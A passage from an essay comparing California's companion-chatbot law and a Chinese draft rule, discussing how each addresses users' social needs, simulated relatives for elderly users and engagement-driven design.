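California's legislators did mention social needs, but only to define which products the law covers. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". The legislators presumably didn't mean to take a side on whether a chatbot can really meet those needs, and nothing in the law depends on the answer. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging heavier use, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill. The final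 law would require Denise's chatbot to do very little for her, because she is an adult, knows that it is software, and isn't suicidal.

The Chinese draft would go further and ban services that simulate an elderly user's relatives. This might protect a confused widower from believing that his son calls every day, but it would deny the same comfort to a widower who knew the calls were simulated. The ban on making the replacement of social interaction a design goal comes closest to addressing the need for human company, but it concerns what companies intend. A company that trained its chatbot on heart reactions, and never asked how its users spent their evenings, could replace much of their social life without having made that a goal.
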